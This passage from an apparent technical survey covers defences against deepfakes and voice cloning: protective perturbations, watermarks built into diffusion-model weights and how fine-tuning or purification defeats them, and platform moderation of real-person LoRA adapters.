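$$\sum_i\left(1-\cos(e_i',e_i^{\text{enc}})\right),$$

where $e_i'$ are the protected photograph's features and $e_i^{\text{enc}}$ the encrypted ones for encoder $i$. The tests on faces covered IP-Adapter FaceID and InstantID, which use two versions of ArcFace. Adapter Shield can also protect artworks, and those tests covered IP-Adapter and IP-Adapter Plus, which use CLIP.

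A perturbation computed for both encoders reduced face similarity to 0.14 for IP-Adapter FaceID and 0.07 for InstantID. However, the same table gives unprotected photographs a similarity of exactly 1.0, which no generator achieves, so the scores probably compare the protected photograph with the original rather than a generated face with the real one. The low scores show that the features changed a great deal, but only the sample images show how much less the generated faces resemble the person.

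The perturbation reduces image quality moderately for faces, to 32.1 decibels, and more for artworks, to 30.8. It transfers only to a limited extent, even between closely related encoders. When it targeted only one version of ArcFace, similarity was 0.02 on that version but 0.29 on the other. For artworks, the corresponding figures were 0.13 and 0.51.

Compression is a more serious weakness. JPEG compression raised the similarity between the features of protected faces and those of the originals from almost zero to about 0.37–0.39. For artworks, the similarity reached almost 0.7. The compression was light, at a quality setting of 90%, and many websites compress uploads more than that.

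The password does not add much security either. Random passwords restored the original features in 1.5% of attempts on faces and 5% on artworks. Jia and colleagues regard this as a slight risk, but someone who has the decryptor can try more than once. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds on a face is

$$1-0.985^{100}\approx 0.78 .$$

Authorized use is also uncertain. The decryptor restored face features with a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, but that test appears to have started from the exact encrypted features. The optimization that protects a photograph stops once the photograph's features reach a similarity of only 0.75 to the encrypted ones, and compression would presumably widen the difference. An owner who trusts a client can avoid these problems by sending the clean original, so a password would mainly help when the client has only the public copy.

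### Commercial services and unprotected copies

Closed commercial services are the hardest to protect against because defenders don't know which encoders they use. Song and colleagues report that IDProtector cut similarity from 0.672 to 0.131 on the Jing Gou service and from 0.199 to 0.098 on Midjourney. Xiong and colleagues tried IDGuardian on four other services, including Seedream 4.0 and Qwen-Image, but they show only sample pictures and report "a certain degree of defense".

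Tests of protections against editing are more discouraging. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) reports that protection weakens substantially on editing models other than the one used to compute it. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that no existing method of this kind worked against closed commercial editors. Jing Gou may be an exception because it uses an encoder similar to ArcFace. If so, its result would be a poor guide to general-purpose editors.

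Unprotected photographs are an even bigger problem here than with fine-tuning, where the attacker usually has to mix them with protected ones. With a zero-shot encoder, the attacker can use a single clean photograph and lose nothing by leaving out the protected ones. Someone who appears in 50 online photographs and protects 49 of them is still exposed through the last one, which may be on a friend's page or an employer's website.

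## Protecting voice recordings against cloning

A voice synthesizer can copy a speaker either by passing a short recording through a speaker encoder, the voice equivalent of a zero-shot face encoder, or by being fine-tuned on several minutes of the person's speech.

Software that uses an encoder first converts the recording into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. It usually cuts the chart into short segments, computes a vector for each and combines the vectors into one embedding that represents the voice. A generator then produces a new spectrogram from this embedding and a text, and another network turns the new spectrogram into sound. In voice conversion, the words come from a recording of somebody else instead of a text.

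Most current voice-cloning systems work from a short recording. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *De-AntiFake* that attackers need no special expertise to clone a voice this way, because open models and commercial services such as ElevenLabs offer it. Fine-tuning is still a threat because, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *SafeSpeech*, it produces better copies, and many models cannot imitate a new speaker without it.

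### AntiFake: moving a voice in several encoders at once

Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023), in *AntiFake*, add a perturbation $\delta$ to a recording $x$ so that clones made from it sound like somebody else. If $g$ is a speaker encoder, $D$ the distance between two embeddings and $M$ a measure of how audible the perturbation is, AntiFake maximizes

$$D\big(g(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big)-\alpha M(\delta).$$

The user cannot know which encoder an attacker will use, so AntiFake optimizes against four encoders of different designs. It can also steer the embedding towards another person's voice. To choose that voice, the program picks sentences by five other speakers and ranks them by their distance from the user's embedding. The user rates how different each voice sounds, and the program combines the two rankings. After the optimization, it clones the protected recording so that the user can hear whether the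 clone still sounds like them and, if so, continue optimizing.

An embedding made from several segments is hard to move as a whole, because segments that have moved far can make up for those that have hardly moved. AntiFake therefore weights each segment by the inverse of the distance it has moved. If one segment has moved by 1 and another by 4, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the optimization works mostly on the segment that has moved less.

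To limit audible damage, AntiFake penalizes changes most at the frequencies where equal-loudness curves show human hearing to be most sensitive. It also accounts for the speech's volume, since loud speech masks quiet noise.

The tests covered 100 speakers and five synthesizers. From 60,000 clones, Yu and colleagues selected 600 that sounded like the victim and passed a speaker verification system, a program that checks whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person. With AntiFake, at least 98.5% of the clones no longer passed, and listeners rated how different they sounded from the victim at almost 4.9 out of 5.

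The table shows how the percentage of clones that no longer passed depended on the encoders AntiFake used. The right-hand column gives an automatic rating of the protected recording's quality, from 1 to 5.

| Encoders used | AdaptVC | SV2TTS | YourTTS | TorToiSe | ElevenLabs | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | 99.6 | 20.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.84 |
| GE2E | 4.8 | 100 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 3.77 |
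| H/ASP | 5.6 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 13.6 | 3.80 |
| ViT | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 100 | 8.6 | 3.74 |
| All four | 99.4 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.7 | 3.37 |

A single encoder gave little protection except against one matching synthesizer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that AntiFake's encoders overlap with those of the four open synthesizers, so its near-perfect scores against them are unsurprising. ElevenLabs is a more realistic test because its encoder is unknown, and 97.7% is a strong result against the 2023 version of the service.

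Using four encoders lowered the audio quality, but 24 participants still rated it at 3.5 out of 5 and transcribed every sentence correctly. Protecting a clip took 197 seconds on a gaming graphics card. The clips averaged less than five seconds, so if the time grows in proportion to length, an hour-long podcast would take about 43 hours. In WashU Engineering's *Defending your voice against deepfakes*, Ning Zhang, one of AntiFake's developers, says that nothing prevents extending the tool to longer recordings or even music.

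### SafeSpeech: recordings with little to learn

SafeSpeech defends against attackers who fine-tune a synthesizer. It makes recordings "unlearnable", an approach that *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024) also describes. SafeSpeech lowers the training loss on protected speech, whereas Anti-DreamBooth raises it on protected photographs. Training on data that the model already reproduces well hardly changes its weights, as with PersGuard's retention term.

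Let $x'$ be the protected recording, $\hat{x}$ the speech that the surrogate model generates from it, and $z$ random noise. SafeSpeech compares their mel-spectrograms and minimizes

$$\lVert x'_{\text{mel}}-\hat{x}_{\text{mel}}\rVert_1+\beta\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{x}_{\text{mel}},z_{\text{mel}})+\lVert\hat{x}_{\text{mel}}-z_{\text{mel}}\rVert_1\right],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ. The left-hand term makes the recording easy to reproduce. The terms in brackets pull the output towards noise, so that a model trained on the recording learns noise instead of the voice. SafeSpeech also penalizes changes that make the protected recording less intelligible or move it far from the original.

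The surrogate, BERT-VITS2, normally trains its generator with eight losses. Some are useless for protecting recordings, such as the word-timing loss, which depends only on the text. Using only the spectrogram loss instead of all eight improved the protection and cut the time per sample from 10.3 to 4.0 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five synthesizers on recordings of one speaker. In each cell below, the left number is the similarity between the clone and the real voice. They count a voice as cloned if this similarity exceeds 0.25. The right number is the percentage of words that a speech recognizer got wrong, which can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

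| Synthesizer | Unprotected | AntiFake | SafeSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 | 0.60 / 24% | 0.25 / 49% | 0.20 / 100% |
| StyleTTS 2 | 0.59 / 24% | 0.21 / 43% | −0.01 / 58% |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 0.67 / 21% | 0.23 / 58% | 0.17 / 95% |
| VITS | 0.65 / 20% | 0.22 / 64% | 0.18 / 93% |
| GlowTTS | 0.47 / 31% | 0.09 / 98% | 0.08 / 102% |

AntiFake reduced the similarity between the clones and the original voice to about 0.25 or less with every synthesizer, although Zhang and colleagues write that earlier methods cannot withstand fine-tuning. SafeSpeech's main advantage is that it also makes the clones unintelligible. Zhang and colleagues argue that this matters because a scammer could use clear speech in a different voice to hide their own identity. That may be true, but it matters little to the person who protected the recording, since the clone would not sound like them.

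The protection was weaker on a second collection, with 18 speakers. StyleTTS 2 still produced fairly clear speech, with 17% of words wrong, and the similarity was 0.27.

In a listening test with 80 people, the quality of the clones fell from 4.7 to 1.1 out of 5. Almost all the participants recognized the protected recordings as the same speaker, but they rated these recordings only 3.2 for naturalness.

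SafeSpeech also worked against synthesizers that clone without fine-tuning. Similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.09 with F5-TTS. With FishSpeech, which incorporates a language model, similarity was still 0.30, above the threshold. SafeSpeech may therefore be less reliable against synthesizers that use language models, although it protected well against BERT-VITS2, which also has a language-model component.

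### VoiceCloak and diffusion-based cloning

Some synthesizers generate speech by diffusion, as image models do. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *VoiceCloak* that older protective perturbations work poorly against these synthesizers because gradients become unreliable over many denoising steps and no single component handles the reference voice.

VoiceCloak therefore attacks the process in four places. To hide the speaker's identity, it moves the recording's features towards the average of speakers of the opposite gender and disrupts the attention layers that combine the reference voice with the new words. To spoil the sound, it enlarges the network's denoising predictions and pushes the network's internal features towards those produced by pure noise.

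Targeting the opposite gender seems to help. When VoiceCloak used only its loss on the speaker's features, a verification system accepted 9% of the clones if that loss targeted the opposite gender and 20% if it had no gender target. AntiFake's results also suggest this. When its target speaker was of the opposite gender, 82% of the clones changed gender, although only 14% of all clones with a target speaker resembled that person.

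With the diffusion model DiffVC, VoiceCloak cut the share of clones that passed verification from 76% to 11% on one set of recordings and from 64% to 20% on another. The best older methods in the comparison cut it to 16% and 30%. When VoiceCloak was tested on two other diffusion models, 14% and 17% of the clones passed. Fifty listeners also found clones made from recordings protected by VoiceCloak less natural and less similar to the speaker than clones made from recordings protected by competing methods. VoiceCloak took 149 seconds to protect one recording.

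Hu and colleagues report success rates of 71% and 63%, counting a success only when the clone both fails verification and sounds bad. This criterion explains much of VoiceCloak's lead, because the older methods mostly left the sound quality intact. Bad sound is less useful than a changed voice against scam calls, since the caller can blame the connection. For a bank, even an 11% chance of a clone passing verification is high, because if attempts were independent, at least one of three would pass about 30% of the time.

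### What remains after purification

Yu and colleagues found that AntiFake still worked fairly well after they processed the recordings with simple audio techniques. Fan and colleagues tried stronger purification on AntiFake and two other protections, AttackVC and VoiceGuard. They cloned the voices of 25 speakers with up to six synthesizers and kept the cases in which a clone of the unprotected voice passed at least one of two verification systems. The table shows the share of clones that passed each system.

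| Protection | No purification | Best existing purification | Fan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% / 16% | 40% / 45% | 66% / 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% / 11% | 73% / 78% | 75% / 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% / 4% | 66% / 71% | 72% / 83% |

The clones also sounded almost as natural as clones of unprotected speech, and 20 listeners found them more like the real speaker than clones made without purification. Fan and colleagues then computed new AttackVC perturbations with full knowledge of their purification method, but more than 80% of the clones still passed one of the systems. Developers may therefore struggle to fix the weakness with an update.

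AntiFake resisted the existing purification methods best, but it was weaker against OpenVoice and SeedVC, two synthesizers it had not been optimized for. Even without purification, between 33% and 46% of their clones passed, compared with 6% or less for the other four synthesizers. AntiFake's good result on ElevenLabs therefore does not guarantee protection on other services. AttackVC and VoiceGuard were not tested on an unfamiliar synthesizer in this comparison, so their lower pass rates before purification make them look better than they are. The newest synthesizers in any of these studies date from 2024, and Yu and colleagues warn that future ones might not use speaker embeddings. Ning Zhang nevertheless told WashU Engineering that he expects adversarial perturbations to remain effective, even if the engineering has to change.

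Fan and colleagues did not include SafeSpeech or VoiceCloak. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests of SafeSpeech, an advanced denoiser raised the similarity from 0.20 to 0.28 and reduced the word errors from 100% to 57%. They call this robust, although 0.28 is above their threshold for a successful clone.

### Audible noise, phone lines and rooms

Hiding a perturbation is harder in sound than in a picture. SafeSpeech uses a budget of 8/255, which is hard to see in a photograph, but listeners in its tests could tell that the speech was less natural. At the chosen setting, the speech was about 60 times as powerful as the perturbation (17.8 decibels), compared with more than 2,000 times for VoiceCloak. Even quiet noise may be noticeable in pauses, where no speech masks it.

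Recordings also change on their way to an attacker. MP3 compression raised the similarity between the original speaker and clones made from SafeSpeech-protected recordings from 0.20 to 0.26, and a filter that removes high frequencies raised it to 0.25, but more than 90% of the words were still wrong. Phone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, can be harsher. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so it removes much of any perturbation outside that range. AntiFake could be especially vulnerable because its hearing model favours perturbations at frequencies that people hear poorly. Frequency filtering weakened it more than the other simple techniques did, but the resulting clones were blurred and none passed verification.

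Zhang and colleagues also tested whether SafeSpeech could protect someone speaking live. A volunteer read aloud in a quiet room while a laptop recorded the voice. A data-centre processor computed a perturbation, which a loudspeaker played as the volunteer spoke, and a phone half a metre away recorded the result. With the perturbation at 40 decibels, two of three synthesizers failed to clone the voice, and at 50 decibels all three failed. The room's background noise was 22 decibels, so the perturbation was clearly audible.

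Playback began after about 14 seconds and then continued, a much shorter wait than the roughly 300 seconds reported for an earlier live system, VSMask. But AntiFake's test clips were all shorter than 14 seconds, so an attacker who records a speaker's opening words may already have enough to clone the voice.

The same problem affects published recordings. SafeSpeech kept its effect when the training data also contained clean speech by four other people, but this does not show whether it works when an attacker has a clean clip of the protected person. A speaker encoder, like a face encoder, needs only one clean sample. Yu and colleagues therefore advise people to limit which recordings of them are public, remove their names from recordings they don't control, and use privacy rules to have others taken down.

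## Watermarks built into open model weights

A watermark hides a signal in the pictures that a model generates, so that somebody with the right detector can later tell which model made them. The signal is usually a string of bits (zeros and ones), too faint for a viewer to notice. A watermark is not designed to make an imitation fail.

The simplest way to watermark a generated picture is to process it after generation, as the original Stable Diffusion software did. But users of open weights can skip that step, just as they can turn off a safety filter. Researchers have therefore trained the watermark into the weights, so that the model adds it while generating the picture.

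A watermark does not stop users from teaching a model new content, including somebody's face. Watermark developers present this as an advantage. *Cert-LAS* (2026), for example, includes sample pictures in which a watermarked Stable Diffusion 1.4 learns new concepts through LoRA and DreamBooth with no visible loss of quality. A watermark can therefore only help to trace misuse afterwards, and only if fine-tuning has not destroyed it.

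### Stable Signature and the image decoder

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, put the mark in the autoencoder's decoder. They first train two networks together, one that hides a 48-bit message in a picture and another, the extractor, that reads it back. They crop, compress and otherwise alter the pictures during this training so that the extractor learns to cope with such changes. They then discard the hiding network, freeze the extractor $W$ and fine-tune the decoder for one chosen message $m$:

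$$L=\text{BCE}\big(m,\,W(D_m(z))\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{image}}\big(D_m(z),\,D(z)\big).$$

$D$ is the original decoder, $D_m$ is the watermarked one, and $z$ is the latent of a training picture. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is low when the extractor recovers the correct bits. The other term keeps the picture close to what the original decoder would produce. The fine-tuning needs fewer than 500 pictures and takes about a minute on one GPU.

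The extractor read 99% of the bits correctly in unaltered pictures, 95% after a crop that kept a tenth of the picture, and 88% after heavy JPEG compression. FID hardly changed, and the decoder learned to put most of the signal in textured areas, where people are least likely to see it.

### How many bits have to match

The extractor returns 48 bits for any picture, including an ordinary photograph, so a detector needs a rule for how many must agree with the signature. If the bits from an unmarked picture are independent and fair, like coin tosses, about 24 will match by chance. The probability that at least 41 match is

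$$\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{i=41}^{48}\binom{48}{i}=\frac{87{,}825{,}941}{281{,}474{,}976{,}710{,}656}\approx 3.1\times10^{-7},$$

or about 3 in 10 million. A platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag about 312 of them. Fernandez and colleagues compare this approach with a detector that looks for the accidental traces a generator leaves. It found half of the generated pictures while wrongly flagging about 1% of real ones, which would be 10 million a day.

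The calculation depends heavily on the bits being independent. Suppose the 48 bits came in 24 pairs and the two bits in a pair were always equal. At least 21 pairs would then have to match, and the chance of that is about 1.4 in 10,000, more than 400 times the chance with independent bits. This matters in practice because the extractor that Fernandez and colleagues first trained gave correlated and biased bits on unmarked pictures, so they had to add a correction before they could use the formula.

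A developer can also give each user a copy with a different signature and check a picture against every signature. More comparisons mean more chances of an accidental match, so the developer has to require more matching bits. With 1,000 signatures, keeping the overall false-alarm rate below one in a million requires at least 44 matching bits.

### AquaLoRA: a mark in the denoising network

Fernandez and colleagues tried to train the mark out of their decoder and found that picture quality suffered before the mark was gone. But a user of open weights can also replace the decoder. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SleeperMark*, found Stable Signature's mark highly vulnerable when the decoder was modified or replaced. Users lose little by changing the decoder, since the subjects and styles they teach a model are mostly in its U-Net.

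Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AquaLoRA*, therefore put the mark in the U-Net itself. They first train a network that converts a message into an offset $\Delta$, a fixed pattern that they can add to any latent, together with a network that reads the message from the finished picture. They then train a LoRA that makes the U-Net add this offset to whatever it generates. If $N_t(z)$ is the latent $z$ with noise added for step $t$, the loss is

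$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(N_t(z+\Delta),t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(N_t(z),t,c)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $c$ for the prompt and both latents receive the same noise. The marked network learns to treat a shifted latent as the original treats an unshifted one. If the original would have finished with a value of 0.40 at some position and the offset there is 0.05, the marked network should finish near 0.45.

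The usual training loss would also pull the model towards the look of the training pictures. When Feng and colleagues used it for the same number of epochs, the generated pictures changed more, and the watermark decoder read only 48% of the bits correctly, which is no better than guessing.

The LoRA's correction has the form $ASB$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix that depends on the message. A developer can therefore change the message without retraining, then merge the correction into the model's weights so that nobody can remove the watermark by leaving out a separate file. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the watermark reader recovered 95.8% of the bits, and FID rose only from 24.3 to 24.9. Switching to any of three other decoders changed bit accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In two tests, bit accuracy was still 93% or 94% after somebody else's finished LoRA was added to a marked model.

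### SleeperMark's hidden trigger

Adding a finished LoRA does not change the watermarked weights, but training the watermarked model changes how it responds. *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) concludes that the methods it tested are vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks, and Xie, Min and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of existing schemes in *RoMa*.

SleeperMark tries to solve this with a backdoor, as PersGuard does for faces. When a prompt begins with a secret string of rare characters, the model adds a fixed offset $\delta$ to the latent, and the offset carries a 48-bit message. Without the string, the model should draw what the original model would have drawn. Let $y$ be an ordinary prompt and $y^+$ the same prompt with the trigger, and let $\hat z_\theta$ be the clean latent that the network estimates at a given step. Training minimizes the average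 of

$$\eta\,w_t\lVert\hat z_\theta(y^+)-\hat z_{\theta^*}(y^+)-\delta\rVert^2+(1-w_t)\lVert\hat z_\theta(y^+)-\hat z_{\theta^*}(y^+)\rVert^2+\lVert\hat z_\theta(y)-\hat z_{\theta^*}(y)\rVert^2 .$$

The term with $\eta$ trains the network to add the offset, and the final term keeps ordinary prompts unmarked. The middle term discourages the network from adding the offset while the latent is still very noisy, because the network's estimate of the finished picture is poor then. The weight $w_t$ controls the transition between the two behaviors. With the published settings, it rises from 0.12 at step 450 of 1,000 to 0.88 at step 50, where little noise remains.

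WatermarkDM, an older method, also uses a trigger, but trains the model to respond with one particular picture. The model memorizes that picture much as DreamBooth memorizes a dog, so new subjects can displace it. SleeperMark puts the trigger in front of 10,000 different prompts and trains the model to produce the same offset every time. The network should therefore learn that the trigger is unrelated to what the picture shows. Later fine-tuning on a dog or a cartoon style changes the content, but should be less likely to change the response to the trigger, which never appears in the captions.

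Wang and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis. The supplement to the conference version, *SleeperMark* (2025), provides some support. It describes fine-tuning the whole marked model on ordinary photographs, where the changes that worked against the mark were mostly in layers that had changed little when the model learned the mark.

Wang and colleagues also compared the three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 before any fine-tuning. DreamSim measures how different a marked model's pictures look from the original model's, so a lower score means they look more alike.

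| Method | Bits read correctly | After image distortions | FID (unmarked: 16.24) | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 99.1% | 87.4% | 16.55 | 0.017 |
| AquaLoRA | 96.9% | 94.7% | 16.86 | 0.176 |
| SleeperMark | 99.2% | 98.0% | 16.72 | 0.108 |

The published average for Stable Signature after distortions is 76.5%, but the eight published results average 87.4%, which is the figure given here. Putting the watermark in the decoder changes the pictures least because the denoising stays the same. AquaLoRA sometimes left visible purple blotches.

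### Detection after DreamBooth and LoRA

Wang and colleagues tested whether the marks survive three kinds of fine-tuning. They used LoRA to teach the marked models a cartoon style from about 1,200 pictures, and DreamBooth to teach them five subjects, one at a time. They also trained ControlNet, an add-on that makes the model follow a drawn outline. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the detector still found the mark, at a false-alarm rate below one in a million. For the two 48-bit methods, that rate requires at least 41 correct bits.

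| Fine-tuning | Steps | WatermarkDM | AquaLoRA | SleeperMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.3 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| LoRA, rank 20 | 20 | 87.5 | 81.8 | 99.9 |
| LoRA, rank 20 | 200 | 74.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| LoRA, rank 20 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 99.2 |
| LoRA, rank 640 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 98.0 |
| DreamBooth | 200 | 88.9 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| DreamBooth | 1,000 | 21.0 | 0.3 | 93.4 |
| ControlNet | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 95.5 |

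AquaLoRA's watermark was almost gone after a short LoRA training run of 200 steps, while SleeperMark's remained in nearly every picture after 2,000. In sample pictures from that test, at least 46 of the 48 bits (95.8%) were correct. The samples also show that the model had learned the new style, the new subject or the outline. This is good for honest users, but it confirms that the watermark does nothing to prevent an unwanted likeness.

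Feng and colleagues wrote that nobody could remove AquaLoRA's mark without also losing what made the customized model distinctive. This need not contradict the table, because they were concerned with the theft of a finished model, where the thief wants to keep its style. Somebody who fine-tunes a general model on a classmate's face has no such style to preserve.

DreamBooth weakened SleeperMark more than LoRA did, probably because it trains all the weights. In one variant of DreamBooth training, the mark faded much sooner, but by step 600 the model was just repeating its few training pictures. Wang and colleagues argue that the mark is no longer worth preserving in a model like that. This is reasonable for a dispute over a commercial product, and such a model would also be of little use for placing a person in a new scene. However, the tests stopped at 1,000 steps, and detection had been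 falling since step 200, so longer training could remove more of the mark.

### Merged, distilled and newer models

Hobbyists often merge models by averaging their weights. Feng and colleagues merged, in equal parts, two models with different AquaLoRA messages. Where the messages had the same bit, the merged model nearly always kept it, and where they differed, the resulting bit was close to random. Fernandez and colleagues had found the same with Stable Signature.

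Two random 48-bit messages agree in about 24 places. A picture from the merged model would match either message in about 23 of those places, plus 12 of the other 24 by chance, for a total of 35, which is short of 41. About one in 1,000 unmarked pictures also reaches 35 matches, so a single picture would be poor evidence. Someone who could generate many pictures from the merged model would have stronger evidence, because the shared bits would stay the same across pictures while the others varied. A merge with an unmarked model, which is likely to be more common as long as few models carry marks, could give a different result.

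Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an older one's outputs, should affect AquaLoRA and SleeperMark differently, though this needs testing. Feng and colleagues chose a fixed pattern for AquaLoRA because diffusion models learn consistent patterns easily, so a new model trained on its marked pictures might also learn the mark. A new model would probably not learn SleeperMark's mark, because ordinary prompts produce unmarked pictures and the training data would not include any made with the trigger.

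The fine-tuning results above come from U-Nets. Wang and colleagues also marked DeepFloyd, which generates pixels directly instead of latents, and the mark again lasted through LoRA training, but DeepFloyd is also a U-Net. SleeperMark trains only the attention layers in the half of the U-Net that expands the grid again. Training the other half changed the generated pictures much more. Diffusion transformers such as FLUX have no such halves, so a developer would have to find other layers that can hold the mark without spoiling the pictures. Stable Signature would be easier to adapt because FLUX also has a decoder, but a mark in that decoder would presumably have the same weakness.

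### Tracing a model or tracing a picture

SleeperMark lets a model's owner test whether another model was derived from it. The owner sends prompts containing the trigger to the suspect model and checks the resulting pictures for the watermark. This needs no access to the weights, so it could work on a website that sells sexual deepfakes made with an open model. The owner can also request as many pictures as necessary, so it hardly matters if the detector misses one in 15. A positive result could support a complaint that the site is violating the model's licence. But the owner can't change the trigger in copies that are already public, and revealing it in one dispute may make it less useful in the next.

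The person in a deepfake, by contrast, wants to know where that particular picture came from. SleeperMark doesn't help, because pictures made with ordinary prompts carry no mark, and nobody else can query a model that runs only on a stranger's computer. Stable Signature and AquaLoRA do mark ordinary pictures, but their marks disappear when somebody changes the decoder or fine-tunes the U-Net. Tracing a deepfake from a personalized model requires a method that marks every picture and lasts through fine-tuning, and no method did both in these tests.

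Even an intact mark would identify only the model. Everyone who downloads the file gets the same signature, so a match would show only that one of perhaps several hundred thousand people made the picture. Giving each user a separate signature would narrow the search. In simulations by Fernandez and colleagues with 100,000 users, the method identified the right user for 98% of unaltered pictures and 40% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. With three such altered pictures from the same person, the chance of identifying that person at least once is $1-0.6^3$, about 78%. But a developer would have to register every download, and a match would lead to the person who registered, who may have passed the file on.

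The base model's watermark also contains no information about the adapter that added the victim's face, and the adapter may be more useful to trace. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) puts a watermark in the adapter itself, but this works only if whoever trains the adapter cooperates.

Treating a mark as proof is also risky. Fernandez and colleagues warn that someone with access to the extractor could add another user's signature to an unmarked picture. This could frame an innocent person or make a genuine photograph look generated. The extractor therefore has to stay private, so victims, journalists and the police would depend on the model's developer to check pictures for them. Even if the developer finds no mark, the picture may be a deepfake from an older model, a rival's model or a fine-tuned copy that has lost its mark.

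## Removing explicit and real-person adapters from hosting platforms

Someone who makes a deepfake may have downloaded the adapter for the victim's face from a hosting site instead of training it. The site can delete that file. Deletion doesn't affect copies people already have, but it stops new users who can't train an adapter themselves or wouldn't bother.

### Counting the adapters

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) listed every model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models. At the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. 80% were LoRA adapters. The models came from only 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975 of them.

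The tag is an imprecise guide because uploaders can leave it off or apply it to people who are hardly famous. One target had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues therefore also manually reviewed the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX models. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these models and Hugging Face hosted 197.

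It is harder to tell how many were meant for sexual pictures. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% were tagged "sexy" but only 46 were tagged "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the models produce.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted adapters using Civitai's own flag for real people instead of the uploaders' tag. In January 2025 the flag was on 33,804 of the site's 221,304 adapters, or 15%. This count is close to the one based on the uploaders' tag, though the two probably cover many of the same files.

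To find out who the targets were, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and had three language models identify each person. They kept a result only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. This left 8,243 people, most often actors. The method only works for people with a public record, so it would miss a classmate or a former partner.

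They also report that the share of NSFW pictures posted on Civitai rose from 41% to 80% between January 2023 and December 2024. Elsewhere they count anything above the mildest of five ratings as NSFW, so the 80% probably includes pictures that are only suggestive.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) covered more sites in their census, *Monet*, searching eight with 99 keywords drawn mostly from the sites' own rules. GPT-5 then classified the results by their descriptions and sample pictures. By 31 May 2026 they had found 23,947 models that advertised a harmful use, 95% of them LoRAs. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with 88% of GPT-5's "harmful" labels.

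That total counts versions and copies separately, and "harmful" covers anything at least one of seven sites restricts. The largest group is models for sexualized poses and camera angles, which only three of the seven sites restrict. More than a third of the models imitate copyrighted characters.

Only 935 of the models depict real people. A keyword search easily misses an adapter whose page gives only a person's name, so this count doesn't mean that the supply fell from over 30,000 to under 1,000.

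### From upload to takedown

A rule against certain adapters works only if the site can tell what an uploaded file does. According to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), sites still rely heavily on the uploader's description, tags, trigger words and sample pictures, which may not reveal the adapter's purpose. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose names contained disguised spellings of sensitive words. A list of celebrities' names would catch many real-person adapters, but not those that imitate private individuals.

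The site could generate test pictures, but it would have to guess the right prompts. For child sexual abuse material, the test itself could produce illegal images. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) therefore examines only the adapter's numbers. The correction $BA$ that a LoRA makes to each layer is, like any matrix, a sum of simple parts:

$$BA=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{T},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0 .$$

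For an input $x$, part $i$ changes the layer's output by $\sigma_i(v_i^{T}x)$ in the direction $u_i$. The adapter can therefore change the output most in the direction $u_1$. The method takes $u_1$ from every layer and joins these vectors into one vector that describes the adapter. Different pairs of $B$ and $A$ with the same product give the same $u_1$ apart from its sign, so the description does not depend on how the file stores the change.

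*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) tests only whether an adapter was trained directly on a harmful category of images, because what an adapter can produce depends on what people combine it with. An adapter trained on ordinary portraits of an actress contains nothing explicit, but it can produce sexual deepfakes when combined with a base model that can generate nudity. A site that bans only explicit adapters would allow it.

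False alarms can also outnumber real cases when the target is rare. Civitai gained about 8,500 adapters a month up to January 2025. Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai was removing roughly 5 to 10 models a month under its commitments on child abuse images. If a detector wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1% of harmless uploads, it would raise about 85 false alarms a month for perhaps ten real cases. Staff could review that many, but a site that automatically deleted every flagged file would mostly delete harmless work.

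When detection fails, the person depicted can report the adapter. Civitai and Hugging Face both accept such reports, but the person first has to learn that the adapter exists. After a removal, the site can compare new uploads with a digital fingerprint of the deleted file, which catches unchanged copies. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share these fingerprints. Sharing could be worthwhile because people seem to copy adapters in bulk without altering them, as suggested by two collections the researchers found with the same 9,982 file names.

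### Civitai and its payment companies

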